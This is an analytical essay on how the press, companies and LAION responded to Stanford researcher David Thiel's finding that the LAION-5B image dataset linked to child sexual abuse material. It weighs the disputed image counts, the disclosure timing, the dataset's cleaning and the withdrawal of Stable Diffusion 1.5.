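# Responses to David Thiel's findings of child abuse images in the LAION-5B dataset

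## What did Thiel report, and how did the press, companies and researchers first respond?

LAION-5B is a public list of about 5.85 billion links to captioned images on the web, published in 2022 by the German nonprofit LAION (Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network). Developers use it to train image generators and other AI systems. On 20 December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is illegal to possess in most countries. LAION took the dataset offline as the report came out. People then disagreed about how significant the finding was and what should happen to training data and models that anyone can download.

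### The dataset

LAION made the list because the leading companies kept their training data private. In *LAION-5B*, the paper that introduced the dataset, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) complained that this secrecy had confined research to a few industrial laboratories. They started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and selected images with alt text, the written descriptions that screen readers read aloud for blind users. Their software downloaded each image and used CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a picture matches a text, to discard poorly matched pairs. This removed about 90% of the original 50 billion images.

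LAION then published the images' web addresses, not the images themselves. Each entry also includes the image's caption, dimensions and match score, along with estimates of whether the image is sexual or has a watermark. Thiel gave copyright as one reason for this design when Hendrix interviewed him for *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023).

To train a model, a developer first runs a program that visits the addresses and downloads whatever is there, producing a populated dataset. For an image generator such as Stable Diffusion, the training software adds noise to each picture, and the model learns to remove it using the caption as a guide. Training on a very large number of pictures adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, until it can turn pure noise into a new picture for a new caption. The finished model consists of weights and contains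 no picture files, though it can sometimes reproduce a training picture closely.

LAION-5B is a list of links, so a person who has only the list doesn't hold any of the images until they download them. Possessing child abuse images is a serious matter in US law, even when it happens by accident. It is unclear how the law treats a list of links, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2023), the most detailed of the first news stories.

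### The study

Thiel was chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university institute that studied harms from technology. Before moving to Stanford around 2020, he had worked for about ten years as a computer security consultant and researcher, and then on security and user safety at Facebook and Instagram.

Thiel's study began with a tip from Alex Champandard, an AI researcher. Champandard had found an entry in the copy of LAION-5B on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, with a caption that appeared to describe child exploitation. He told 404 Media that he had also noticed an earlier complaint about the dataset that Hugging Face received in August 2022. One of LAION-5B's engineers replied in March 2023 that the link was dead but that they had removed the entry anyway because of the caption. Champandard called the seven-month wait "highly questionable."

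Thiel told Hendrix that he checked the sample he received with the tip and got no matches. The tip still raised the question of how to find out whether the dataset contained such material, and he started working on that in about September 2023.

Most US institutions may not legally view child sexual abuse material, even to confirm what it is, so Thiel relied on hash matching, which compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images without anyone viewing it. He submitted web addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches an image and computes a perceptual hash, a fingerprint that still matches after small changes to the file. He also compared exact hashes, which fail to match if the file changes at all, with a database from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for reports of such material. Matches went to the Canadian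 Centre for Child Protection (C3P), whose staff may lawfully view the images and could reject false matches.

Thiel found 3,226 entries suspected of containing abuse images, and outside bodies validated 1,008 of them. He had examined more than 32 million entries, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). That is about half of one percent of LAION-5B. Because he chose the entries he thought most likely to contain abuse images, the result cannot be scaled up to the whole dataset. It also does not show that the rest of the dataset is free of such images.

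Thiel called his total "a significant undercount" in the report. Databases of known images are incomplete, and about 30% of the links he checked had died since 2022. If abuse images had disappeared at the same rate as other images, the original number would have been about 43% higher than the one he found, which fits the 30 to 50% he suggested to Hendrix. He went on to say that his "gut feeling", an informed guess, was two to five times, and then, a little inconsistently, that the true figure was not massively bigger than what he had detected.

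### Why the totals differ

News reports in the first two weeks gave the number of images as 1,008, as 1,679, or as more than 3,200. The first and last figures are easy to reconcile, because the 1,008 validated entries are part of the 3,226 suspected ones. The remaining 2,218 were unconfirmed but could still be abuse images. C3P could not always tell a subject's age from the picture, and Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* says C3P confirmed matches "where possible."

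The observatory also announced a lower figure, "hundreds" of known images, meaning images whose fingerprints were already in a database. The abstract of Thiel (2023), *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, gives "many hundreds." It also mentions many new candidates that outside parties later verified, and the two groups together could plausibly make up the thousand or so validated entries. Some pictures appear in the dataset more than once, so there are fewer distinct pictures than entries.

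The origin of the figure 1,679 is less clear. Emilia David (2023), in *AI image training dataset found to include child sexual abuse imagery*, for the technology site The Verge, gave it as the minimum number of illegal images. Gupta (2024), in *LAION and the Challenges of Preventing AI-Generated CSAM*, gave the same minimum and attributed it to the observatory. Neither explained where it came from.

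It is unclear where the figure of 1,679 in David's Verge article came from. Thiel may have changed the number after publication. Stanford's repository records seven modifications to the report, three on 21 December 2023, one each on 22, 23 and 26 December, and the last on 23 April 2024, but does not describe any of them. David's article is dated 20 December, before the first modification, so a later revision can explain her figure only if The Verge updated its text afterwards. Journalists may instead have worked from different drafts. 404 Media, which received the report before publication, gave 3,226 in its first sentence and "at least 2,000" further down. The safest figures to use are 1,008 validated and 3,226 suspected.

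### What the report said about the models

Thiel made two claims in the report, and he was much more confident of one than of the other. The firm claim was about possession: anyone with a LAION-5B dataset populated even in late 2023 had thousands of illegal images. (The word "thousands" depends on the suspected entries and the expected undercount, since the validated ones alone come to about one thousand.)

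Thiel was cautious about how much the CSAM influenced models trained on the dataset. Researchers had generally assumed that image generators could produce CSAM because they combined two things they had learned separately, adult sexual content and ordinary pictures of children. Thiel did not reject that explanation, and he conceded that the amount of CSAM he found did not necessarily mean that it "drastically influences the output of the model" beyond this ability to combine. But he thought it "likely does still exert influence," and he was more worried about pictures that recur in the dataset, because repetition could reinforce the likeness of a particular victim.

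Given the numbers, his caution seems right to us. A few thousand pictures among billions is a very small share, and the count covered all of LAION-5B, while the makers of Stable Diffusion trained it on subsets. But pictures whose links had died by 2023 may have been online during training. We also can't tell from a count of links how much a model learned from the pictures. That would take an experiment, such as training one model with the images and one without, and training the first would be illegal almost anywhere.

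Press coverage did not report the concession accurately. O'Brien and Hadero (2023) wrote in the Associated Press (AP) story *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* that the images "have made it easier" for AI systems to produce realistic abuse imagery, which presents a likely influence as an established one. Emilia David slightly understated the influence, writing that the material does not necessarily affect output at all, though she added that a model might have learned something from it.

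### The press coverage

404 Media, a technology news site, gave both totals in its opening sentence and described the dataset as links to images. It focused mainly on what LAION had known and on the legal position of people who had downloaded the data. It quoted Thiel as saying that anyone who had downloaded "that full dataset" would "absolutely have CSAM," which is true only of a copy with the images downloaded, not of the list of links alone. Its follow-up the next summer, *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse Material*, was more exact and said that downloaders had possessed links.

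AP reached far more readers, because newspapers and broadcasters across the US carry its stories. O'Brien and Hadero opened with "thousands of images of child sexual abuse" hidden inside the foundation of AI image generators, and didn't call the images suspected until the fourth paragraph. They stressed how hastily companies had brought these products to market, and the use of such tools to make nude images of real teenagers. They called LAION an "index" but didn't explain that it stores no pictures. The Marshall Independent's version, *Study shows AI image-generators being trained on explicit photos of children* (2023), includes a sentence saying that outside bodies had validated roughly 1,000 images. That sentence is missing from the text on Fortune's site that morning and from the PBS version, *Study shows AI image-generators are being trained on explicit photos of children* (2023), published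 that evening.

Bloomberg was the most careful about the count. Bloomberg Law's *Large AI Dataset Has Over 1,000 Child Abuse Images, Report Says* (2023) led with "at least 1,008 instances" and treated the thousands of others as suspected. Its opening stressed the danger that AI products could create new and realistic abuse content. It was less careful in describing LAION-5B as containing images and captions, since the dataset holds links to images rather than the images themselves.

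Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* also reported "over 1,000" images, did not mention links, and once called the dataset a "model." Its main theme was that AI developers do not keep or share clear records of their training data. LAION-5B is an awkward example of this problem, since Thiel could study it only because LAION had published it.

Some shorter stories explained the dataset's structure better. The Register said that LAION-5B does not include the images, and Gizmodo called it a list of links. Gizmodo also credited PhotoDNA with finding all 3,226 suspected entries, but Thiel had used other tools as well. Fortune (2023) mentioned links in a staff-written article that reported "more than 1,000" images, a day after it had carried an AP story that reported "more than 3,200."

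A reader of the AP or Axios story could easily have thought that LAION had distributed the images rather than links to them. The difference matters a good deal in deciding who had possessed illegal material, though it is small for a victim or for a model trained on the images, because the training software used the links to download them.

### What LAION had said since 2021

404 Media found public messages from 2021, two years before Thiel's report, in which LAION staff discussed the risk of illegal content in its dataset. The messages were on LAION's server on Discord, a chat platform. A researcher had asked how LAION handled potentially illegal data. Richard Vencu, LAION's lead engineer, replied that distributing a link to such an image could perhaps "be deemed illegal." He wrote that LAION had tried to remove such content, but "there's no guarantee all of them are out."

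This is good evidence that LAION understood the danger, but it doesn't show that anyone there knew of a particular abuse image, and the exchange took place before LAION-5B was published. LAION also raised the concern publicly. In the 2022 paper, Schuhmann and colleagues, including Vencu, warned that harmful images were likely to get past automated filters, said they had tried to filter out illegal content, and strongly recommended using the dataset only for academic research. Christoph Schuhmann, LAION's founder, told Bloomberg in 2023 that he knew of no CSAM in LAION-5B, but admitted that he had not reviewed the data in great depth. The criticism that still holds is that LAION foresaw the problem but published the dataset without checking it against databases of known abuse images.

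### The companies' replies

A spokesperson for Stability AI, the London company that had funded LAION-5B's development, told 404 Media that another startup, Runway, had released Stable Diffusion 1.5, the open image generator that Thiel wanted withdrawn. Stability AI said it had trained its own models on "a filtered subset" of the dataset and adjusted them further after training, and that it ran filters on the service it hosts. It told The Register that it had disagreed with Runway's decision to release version 1.5.

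The Register asked whether the company had known about CSAM in LAION-5B and whether any had entered its models. The spokesperson declined to clarify the first point and did not address the second. We cannot tell from the word "filtered" what the filter removed. Filters on a hosted service also do not affect copies that people run on their own computers.

Google said that its image generator, Imagen, had never used LAION-5B, and that only the first research version, which it never released, had used LAION-400M, an earlier and smaller LAION dataset. 404 Media corrected its story accordingly. Google did not say what later versions of Imagen had used. OpenAI told AP that it did not use LAION data and had trained its models to refuse requests for sexual content involving minors.

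Common Crawl was the source of LAION's links. Its executive director, Rich Skrenta, told AP it was "incumbent on" LAION to scan and filter what it took.

Hugging Face hosted copies of the dataset, and a spokesperson told 404 Media that the company would act against datasets found to have links to CSAM. The company added that it scans uploads and acts on reports, but that a dataset of outside links "poses additional challenges" because the offending pictures are on other people's sites. This is a fair description of the difficulty, but it does not explain why the 2022 complaint took seven months.

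After Champandard raised the matter on Twitter, but before Thiel published, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, Margaret Mitchell, wrote on Mastodon that people had put much effort into looking for CSAM and that "none has been found." She was objecting to attacks on colleagues, whom some users were treating as if they were pedophiles. Her statement may well have been accurate at the time, since Thiel's own first sample also produced no matches. But people who lack access to databases of known images, and who may not lawfully look at what they are searching for, were unlikely to find much.

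### Researchers' commentaries

Two essays in *Tech Policy Press* on 2 January 2024 treated the finding as a sign of a wider problem. In one of them, *LAION-5B, Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the Original Sin of Generative AI*, the artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio (2024) argued that policymakers and journalists had listened to industry and ignored the people who studied training data. His main example was Abeba Birhane, who, with coauthors, had documented misogynistic and racist content in LAION's data in 2021. He thought the presence of worse material would have surprised nobody if people had taken that work seriously. Salvaggio also referred to "more than 1,000 URLs," which was more exact than most of the news coverage.

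Salvaggio also noticed that, in the two weeks after the report, several websites took down the tools that let artists and independent researchers search LAION's data. He accepted the reason, since nobody wants a tool that leads people to abuse images, but he called it "a deep irony" that people had lost the means of examining the data. Artists could no longer check whether it included their work.

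Ritwik Gupta, a computer vision researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, focused more on institutions, urging everyone working on generative AI to check their servers for affected datasets and models. He also went further than Thiel about the models, arguing that their weights can memorize training images and so might contain near-copies of real abuse images. Such models do memorize some training images, but Thiel's count of links could not establish whether they had memorized these.

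Gupta's sharpest criticism was of NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, which had accepted the LAION-5B paper and named it best paper in the datasets and benchmarks track. He wrote that reviewers had raised severe ethical concerns about copyrighted and harmful material, but that the ethics reviewers still recommended acceptance after acknowledging that the dataset would circulate whether or not NeurIPS took the paper. They were probably right about that, and rejecting the paper would not have removed any links from the dataset. That reasoning supports accepting the paper more than it supports giving it an award. NeurIPS could also have made acceptance conditional on a check against known abuse images, which requires a child safety organization's help but no new technology.

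## How did LAION answer, and were its objections sound?

Between December 2023 and August 2024, LAION went from defending its filters to warning others not to rely on filters alone, and it thanked Thiel for his work. It still objected to how he had released his findings and thought other people had exaggerated them.

### From the takedown to Re-LAION-5B

LAION published a short statement on 19 December 2023, the day before Thiel's report came out. LAION (2023) wrote that its datasets "offer only links to content on the public web, with no images" and that it had developed "rigorous filters" against illegal content. It was already working with the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child abuse images online and gets hosts to remove them. It was taking the datasets down temporarily, "in an abundance of caution," and it invited the Stanford researchers to join its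 community and help improve the filters.

After talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, LAION ended its statement by pointing out that EU law required such data to be deleted immediately. This mattered mostly for people who had already downloaded the list, because taking it offline did not delete their copies.

Hendrix called the statement "sort of defensive," which seems fair. LAION did not answer further questions from Fortune, so it remained unclear how a thousand illegal images had passed the filters. Thiel had the impression that the dataset was built by AI enthusiasts without much experience of safety measures. He told Hendrix that the filters had undoubtedly removed some material and that LAION's labels for sexual content had helped his own study. But he thought the filters were partly ill-conceived, and that with a child safety organization's help LAION could have excluded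 every known abuse image while assembling the list.

LAION accepted most of this when it released Re-LAION-5B, the cleaned version, on 30 August 2024. LAION (2024) wrote that the best current filters "alone are not reliable enough," and advised anyone building a dataset from the web to get lists of fingerprints from expert organizations. In early 2023, LAION had computed exact fingerprints of the dataset's pictures, originally to protect users if somebody replaced the picture at an old address with a harmful one. For the cleaned version, it compared these with fingerprints from the IWF, C3P and Thiel, and removed 2,236 links without opening any of them.

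Thiel had warned that cleaning a public dataset could do harm. Anyone who compared the old version with the new one could see what had gone, and a list of a few thousand removed links would be a guide to the images. LAION's solution was to remove tens of millions of other entries at the same time, so that a comparison would not single out the matched ones. It released two versions, one with about 65 million fewer entries and a stricter one with about 176 million fewer. (LAION gives the total for Re-LAION-5B as about 5.5 billion, which is lower than those removals would leave, and does not explain the difference.)

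LAION also removed links to ordinary private photographs of children that Human Rights Watch had reported. Human Rights Watch (2024) counted 720 Australian and Brazilian children in the images it found, while LAION counted 399 links. LAION said that many of the 399 did not contain private information, but it removed every link that matched.

Thiel told 404 Media in December that the LAION datasets "kind of just need to be scratched." In August, in the AP story that Newsday carried, he commended LAION for significant improvements and said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models." His position changed less than these remarks suggest, since he had also told Hendrix that the data might remain usable if someone substantially reworked it.

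### The complaint about notice

LAION's sharpest criticism of Thiel was about timing. It wrote that it had learned of the report from Bloomberg only one day before publication, although Stanford had known about the problem for "many weeks or even months." LAION considered it good safety practice to tell the affected organization first, so that it has time to act.

Nobody disputes that Thiel did not communicate with LAION before the report's release. He told 404 Media this himself, and added, "We're not intending this as some kind of gotcha." According to Gizmodo's *An Influential AI Dataset Contains Thousands of Suspected Child Sexual Abuse Images*, LAION took the dataset offline after receiving an embargoed copy of the report. Gizmodo did not say who had sent it. A journalist asking for comment could have done so, which would fit LAION's account.

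LAION had in mind coordinated disclosure, a practice in computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw in a product tells the maker privately, and the two agree on a publication date, often about 90 days later. The delay protects users, because publishing a flaw shows attackers how to break into unrepaired systems. Thiel, a former security consultant, must have known the custom.

Thiel's case differed from an ordinary software flaw because the images were on other people's websites, where LAION could not remove them. C3P and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children were better placed to get them taken down and could do most for the victims, and Thiel did warn both early by reporting the addresses to them. When Stanford Internet Observatory announced the study, it said that removal was in progress.

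The other difference is that LAION could not have repaired the dataset quietly. Hosts stored it with a public record of every change, so a small correction would have exposed the links it removed. Thiel also published totals rather than addresses, so his report gave a would-be offender much less help than a typical report of a software flaw gives an attacker.

These are good reasons for not asking LAION to delete a few thousand entries in October, but weaker reasons for telling it nothing. LAION could have taken the whole dataset offline without revealing any individual link, as it did on the day it heard. Thiel could also have sent it fingerprints instead of addresses, as he did in February and April 2024. At least one news organization knew about the report before LAION did, so a need for secrecy cannot explain why LAION wasn't told.

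Thiel had some reason to doubt that a private warning would work. The person who tipped him off had failed to get anyone to act, and an earlier complaint about a single entry had taken seven months to resolve. He also needed time to establish that there was a problem, because his first sample produced no matches. A warning would have been premature in September but perhaps not in late November, though it is not public when C3P validated the images.

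We think LAION was right to complain, but that the harm was smaller than its complaint implied. LAION wrote that it could respond "only with substantial delay," yet the dataset was offline before the report appeared. An earlier warning would have prevented some weeks of further downloads, but not removed the copies already in circulation. Nobody has said how many downloads took place in those weeks. Thiel does not seem to have replied publicly to the complaint, and his comments on the August release were about LAION's improvements and the models.

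### Is 2,236 an upper limit?

LAION's other objection was to claims that the dataset had many thousands of links to suspected CSAM. It combined matches from three sources to reach a figure of 2,236, which it called a "strict upper bound", and wrote that this number "clearly refutes" those claims.

| Source of fingerprints | Last list received | Fingerprints | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|---|
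| C3P | 20 March 2024 | 14 million | 1,129 |
| IWF | 26 March 2024 | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 24 April 2024 | 3,114 | 1,714 |

LAION gave the total of these matches as 2,236, but they add up to 2,861. The difference of 625 presumably comes from links that matched more than one list.

LAION argued that the C3P and IWF lists covered all the abuse images on the public web that those organizations knew about. It said some of the matched links would be dead and some might lead to legal pictures, so the true number could only be lower than 2,236. This is a reasonable argument about the links that matched. LAION sometimes limited its claim in that way, as did its scientific lead, Jenia Jitsev, when he described the new dataset on Twitter as cleaned of links known to the two partners, 404 Media reported. But LAION also wrote that the number of links in the whole original dataset was in the range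 of one to two thousand "and not larger," which doesn't follow, because the lists couldn't match abuse images that the two organizations didn't know about.

LAION used exact fingerprints, which miss the shrunken and recompressed copies that are common on websites. Thiel had used exact fingerprints too, but only as an addition to perceptual ones, and he told Hendrix that they were "not the most desirable way to do it." LAION's own results give an idea of how much the exact method missed. C3P's and the IWF's lists together produced at most 1,147 matches. At least 1,089 of the 2,236 links, nearly half, were therefore found only because Thiel had supplied his list. If the 16.2 million fingerprints from the two organizations had been enough to find everything, his 3,114 would have added nothing. (Some of the pictures on his list were suspected and not confirmed, so the real gap may be narrower.)

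A list of known images also cannot match a picture that nobody has reported, and Thiel's study found new candidates that outside organizations then verified. The number of matches depends heavily on which list is used. C3P's list was about six times as long as the IWF's but produced about 63 times as many matches, and a better list might have found still more.

The overlap between the lists allows a rough estimate of what both missed. If the 625 duplicates are links on more than one list, then Thiel's list included about 55% of C3P's matches. If it also included about 55% of all the links that such methods could find, the total would be about 3,100, well above the supposed limit. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by seeing how many of the animals in a second catch were also in the first. Both lists depended on images that were already known, which makes the overlap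 larger and the estimate too low. Any legal pictures on Thiel's list would make the estimate too high.

LAION and Thiel also drew opposite conclusions from dead links. LAION argued that dead links left fewer addresses leading to abuse images, while Thiel argued that they kept him from counting pictures that had been online when developers trained their models. Both are right, because LAION's point concerns what someone can download today and Thiel's concerns what went into a model in 2022.

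LAION was too confident even about the links that matched. It subtracted the 1,008 validated entries from 2,236 and concluded that the remaining 1,228 were very likely dead, reasoning partly that child protection organizations already knew about them and would have had them taken down. But its log records only one match by web address. The others were matches between pictures, and an organization that knows a picture may not know everywhere it has been posted. C3P could also have failed to validate an entry with a live link because it could not tell the subject's age.

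LAION also presented Thiel's numbers selectively. It compared its total with his 1,008 validated entries but did not mention his 3,226 suspected ones, a figure higher than LAION's own upper limit. It added that no third party had checked the 1,008 since publication, a strange complaint given that outside organizations, including LAION's partner C3P, had done the original validation.

Thiel's larger estimate is not well supported either. Besides dead links and incomplete lists, he gave two other reasons in his report for an undercount: he had no access to LAION's original images, and the labels he used to choose entries were not very accurate. These problems show that he missed some images, but not how many. He guessed that the true number was two to five times what he found, but didn't specify whether he was starting from the validated entries, which would mean roughly 2,000 to 5,000 images,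 or the suspected ones, which would mean roughly 6,500 to 16,000.

We think LAION-5B most likely linked to several thousand abuse images in 2022, when the links were new. To confirm the number, an organization legally permitted to hold such images would have to run perceptual matching on a nearly complete early copy of the pictures. Even that would miss abuse images that aren't on any list of known ones.

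### "Only links"

LAION stressed in both statements that it distributed links, not pictures. In the legal notice at the end of the 2024 announcement, it added that it "has never distributed image content itself" and was not responsible for what people could reach through the links.

The description of the dataset is correct, but it does not help anyone who trained a model, because, as Thiel pointed out to Hendrix, training requires downloading the images. Some people compared the dataset to a copy of the internet, which is bound to contain some illegal material. Thiel answered, "You're operationalizing it by training the models on those things," in comments to 404 Media. In his view, a list made for training cannot be considered separately from the downloading it is meant for.

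The phrase "only links" also describes only what LAION published. Its software had to fetch each picture to check it against its caption, and a program cannot compute a picture's fingerprint without reading the file. LAION's staff did not look at the pictures, and LAION may not have kept them, but its systems must have handled some of the illegal ones, at least briefly.

Links to abuse images can still cause harm. Thiel was unsure whether he could lawfully publish a couple of thousand of them. 404 Media reported that US federal law covers stored data that can be converted into an abuse image. It is unclear whether a web address counts. LAION itself treated the links as dangerous when it took the dataset offline and then hid their removal among millions of other removals.

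LAION made a better point about the websites. It was worried that about a thousand links to known abuse images still worked more than a year after it had assembled the dataset, and it called on the police to do more about the sites that hosted them. Thiel agreed that hosts were part of the problem. He told Hendrix that many platforms check a picture only when a user uploads it, so they miss pictures posted before the checks began or before anyone added the image to a database. He suggested that they scan their old content again. That would help victims even if nobody was building a dataset, but it would not excuse dataset builders from running the same check.

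### One in a million

Alec Muffett, in *Suffice it to say that everyone in possession of a copy of ...*, made the best-known version of the argument that the numbers were too small to matter. Muffett is a British security engineer who has campaigned against the scanning of private messages. He took 5,000 as a generous reading of Thiel's "hundreds if not thousands" of images and divided it by five billion, which gives 0.0001%, or one in a million. He noted that the US Food and Drug Administration tolerates up to nine milligrams of rodent droppings per kilogram in some foods, which is nine times that proportion. Regulators accept that food cannot be perfectly clean, he argued, and a dataset scraped from the web probably cannot be either. He suggested that a journalist ask Thiel how much filtering would be enough.

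The arithmetic is right, and LAION's own percentages are even smaller, at 0.000017% for the validated entries and 0.000038% for all the links it removed. Muffett is also right that reaching zero is impossible. Bryce Westlake, who studies online child exploitation at San José State University, told 404 Media that society will accept only 0% and that "it's impossible to do." Thiel did not disagree. He wrote in a post, which Muffett quoted, that it was "not surprising" to find some CSAM in a crawl of the public web, but that "there's no reason to go gather data on that scale without appropriate safeguards."

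The comparison with food fails because the harms are different. A trace of dirt in flour is tolerable because a small dose does the eater no harm, but an abuse image is just as harmful to the child in it however many other images are on the same list. Dan Sexton, the IWF's chief technology officer, told 404 Media that for a child whose abuse images are circulating, getting them excluded from any place, including datasets, "is massive." American food rules are also stricter than Muffett's example implies, since a producer who stays under the limit must still follow ordinary hygiene practices.

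The very small percentage makes it unlikely that these pictures had much effect on what an image generator does in general, and Thiel had conceded nearly as much. But it does not show how often each picture appears. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) cites an estimate that LAION-5B contained 700 million duplicate images, about 12% of the total. Five thousand entries could be 5,000 different pictures or 500 pictures that each appear ten times. The percentage is the same, but in the second case a model is more likely to learn the faces of particular victims, which is why repetition worried Thiel.

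A picture can also influence a model even if it makes up only a small share of the training data. According to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), researchers have made Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen produce almost identical copies of individual training images, though nobody has shown this for the abuse images in LAION-5B.

Thiel's recommendation is a fairly good answer to Muffett's question about how much would be enough, though it doesn't set a percentage. He wanted dataset builders to check their links against lists of known abuse images before publishing, with help from a child safety organization. LAION did this for Re-LAION-5B, but it could promise only that the dataset was free of the links its partners' lists had allowed it to find by July 2024.

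## Do the findings justify restricting open datasets and open image models?

People who argue about this often have different restrictions in mind. LAION cleaned its dataset and now asks users to identify themselves before they download it. Others want hosts to stop distributing such datasets, or to withdraw models already trained on them. Links to abuse images are reason enough to clean a dataset, whatever a model learned from the pictures. The case for withdrawing a model depends more on what it can produce and whether fewer people would misuse it afterwards.

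### What Thiel recommended

Thiel criticised the datasets most strongly on 20 December 2023, the day his report came out. "Places should no longer host those datasets for download," he told 404 Media, though he thought there might be an argument for keeping research copies and cleaning them. He told AP's O'Brien and Hadero that a scrape of the entire internet "should have been confined to a research operation, if anything." In the report, he also recommended that hosts stop distributing, where feasible, versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safety measures.

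Thiel sounded more supportive of openness when Hendrix interviewed him nine days later. He had long worked with open-source software and disagreed with colleagues who thought open models should not exist. He hoped to find a safer form of the LAION data that researchers could keep using, and he said some people still needed to study Stable Diffusion 1.5. Hendrix asked him about the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bill that two members of the US Congress had proposed days after the report. Thiel had not had time to study it, but he thought the law should focus on transparency and "not necessarily" on strict rules about distribution or hosting.

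In the same interview, he called version 1.5 "a toxic base-level model" and a clear net negative, and said that most of the harm was in the models, not the datasets. His call in August 2024 to withdraw the "tainted models" was therefore consistent with a view he had already expressed.

These statements are mostly consistent. Someone can ask hosts to drop a dataset voluntarily and still doubt that the law should force them to. Thiel also made an exception for research from the start, since he addressed part of his report to people who "need to maintain copies" of the data. By August he was also judging a different dataset, which LAION had cleaned with his help.

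His position on the models is harder to reconcile with his caution about law. Thiel estimated that there were probably thousands of models based on version 1.5. Unless the law requires hosts to withdraw them, every host would have to do so voluntarily. Calling a model "tainted" also conflates two complaints, that it learned from abuse images and that it can produce them. A model trained without abuse images may still be able to produce them.

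### The argument for withdrawing models

David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and Dave Willner argued for withdrawal in IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), starting with misuse. In June 2023, six months before the LAION-5B report, the Stanford Internet Observatory and the child safety nonprofit Thorn had found offenders using open image generators to make abuse images, sometimes of particular victims. That October, the IWF reported on more than 11,000 AI-generated images that users of one forum had posted in a month, and judged nearly 3,000 of them criminal.

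Harris and Willner also argued on moral grounds that using a model trained on abuse images "inherently revictimizes" the children in them, even if the user makes something harmless.

They expected some companies to ignore voluntary commitments and others to act too slowly, so they wanted the law to impose several duties:

- Developers would check their training data for abuse images, and report and remove what they found.
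- Developers would mark generated pictures so that people could trace them to a model.
- Hosts would remove any model that had learned from CSAM or could produce it, and restore it only after a rebuild without those images.
- Hosts would permanently remove models that somebody had deliberately adapted with abuse images.
- App stores, search engines and payment companies would cut off apps that turn ordinary photographs into nudes.

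The moral argument requires that version 1.5 actually learned from abuse images. Harris and Willner treated this as established for every model trained on LAION-5B, which is too broad, because developers used different parts of the dataset. For version 1.5 they are very probably right. According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, the first stage of training ran for 237,000 steps. At the card's batch size of 2,048, that comes to about 485 million pictures, drawn from LAION-5B's English-language part of roughly two billion. LAION later found 788 matches with Thiel's fingerprints in that part. If the software picked entries at random, it would have used somewhat under 200 of the 788 in this stage alone. (Some of those may have been legal pictures, and later stages, which used narrower selections, may have added others.)

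Such a small number of images matters mainly if they are repeated in the training data, as Thiel had warned. The developers did not remove duplicates and acknowledged in the model card that they had observed "some degree of memorization" of repeated images.

Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024) includes the weaker argument that a model trained with CSAM has different weights from one trained without it. This is true, but removing any other set of pictures would change the weights too.

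Misuse is the better reason for withdrawal, and it would apply even if LAION-5B had contained no abuse images. Thorn found that offenders used models derived from Stable Diffusion 1.5 more than any others. In the offender communities it sampled, photorealistic AI-generated images stayed at around 1% of all abuse files. But the photorealistic share of AI-generated images rose from about 66% to 82.8%, which makes it harder for investigators to tell which pictures show a real child in danger. Thiel told Hendrix of at least five recent cases in which someone had apparently used models derived from Stable Diffusion to make explicit pictures of schoolchildren.

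The problem with a duty to remove every model "capable of producing CSAM" is that it could apply to almost any open image generator that has learned what children and naked adults look like. Thorn's version is a little milder because hosts would take such models down only until their makers add protections.

### The removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stable Diffusion 1.5 disappeared from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024. Jeff Allen, a data scientist at the Integrity Institute, had counted more than six million downloads there in the previous month, which made it the site's most popular image generator.

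Harris and Willner called the model's removal a "major triumph" and said it came "seemingly in response to our questions." They had asked Hugging Face why it hosted the model, and a spokesperson had replied by describing the company's safety tools in general terms. After the model was removed, the spokesperson said that Hugging Face had not taken it down and referred them to Runway, which did not respond.

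Runway did answer AP, whose story ABC News published as *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The company called the removal a "planned deprecation of research models and code that have not been actively maintained" and did not mention child abuse images. According to the same story, Harris had contacted Runway only days earlier.

Both explanations could be true. The model was almost two years old, and Stability AI had long since released newer versions, so retiring it would have been routine. But given the timing, the questions probably at least hastened the decision. Thorn, which had advised Harris and Willner for several months, also thought their outreach had probably prompted Runway to act, but noted that nobody had confirmed this.

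Civitai, a site where users share image models, kept version 1.5 and hundreds of models derived from it. A spokesperson told Harris and Willner that the company did not know what data the model was trained on, and would remove it only if there was evidence of misuse. Neither reason is convincing, because the model's developers had named LAION's data in its documentation, and Thorn and the Stanford Internet Observatory had published evidence of misuse more than a year earlier. Civitai had also agreed in April 2024 to child safety principles organized by Thorn, including one to limit the distribution of models used to make abuse material. In November, Thorn found no sign of a similar removal on Civitai or GitHub.

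The model also returned to Hugging Face, where a community group had a copy by early September 2024. In November 2025 a listing on the site gave a figure of 2.36 million for the model, apparently the previous month's downloads. The site still hosted a copy in August 2026, with a notice that it was a mirror of Runway's deprecated original and had no connection with the company.

If the two download figures are comparable, monthly downloads from the main copy fell by about 60% in 15 months. Runway's decision can't be credited with the whole drop, because some users must have moved to newer models or other copies. Download counts also don't show what people do with a model, and the most determined offenders probably had it already. Lloyd Richardson of C3P had told AP in December 2023, "We can't take that back." More than a year after the removal, Mithani (2025) wrote in *How Congress Could Stifle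 The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that many AI-generated abuse images still came from open models with real abuse images in their training data.

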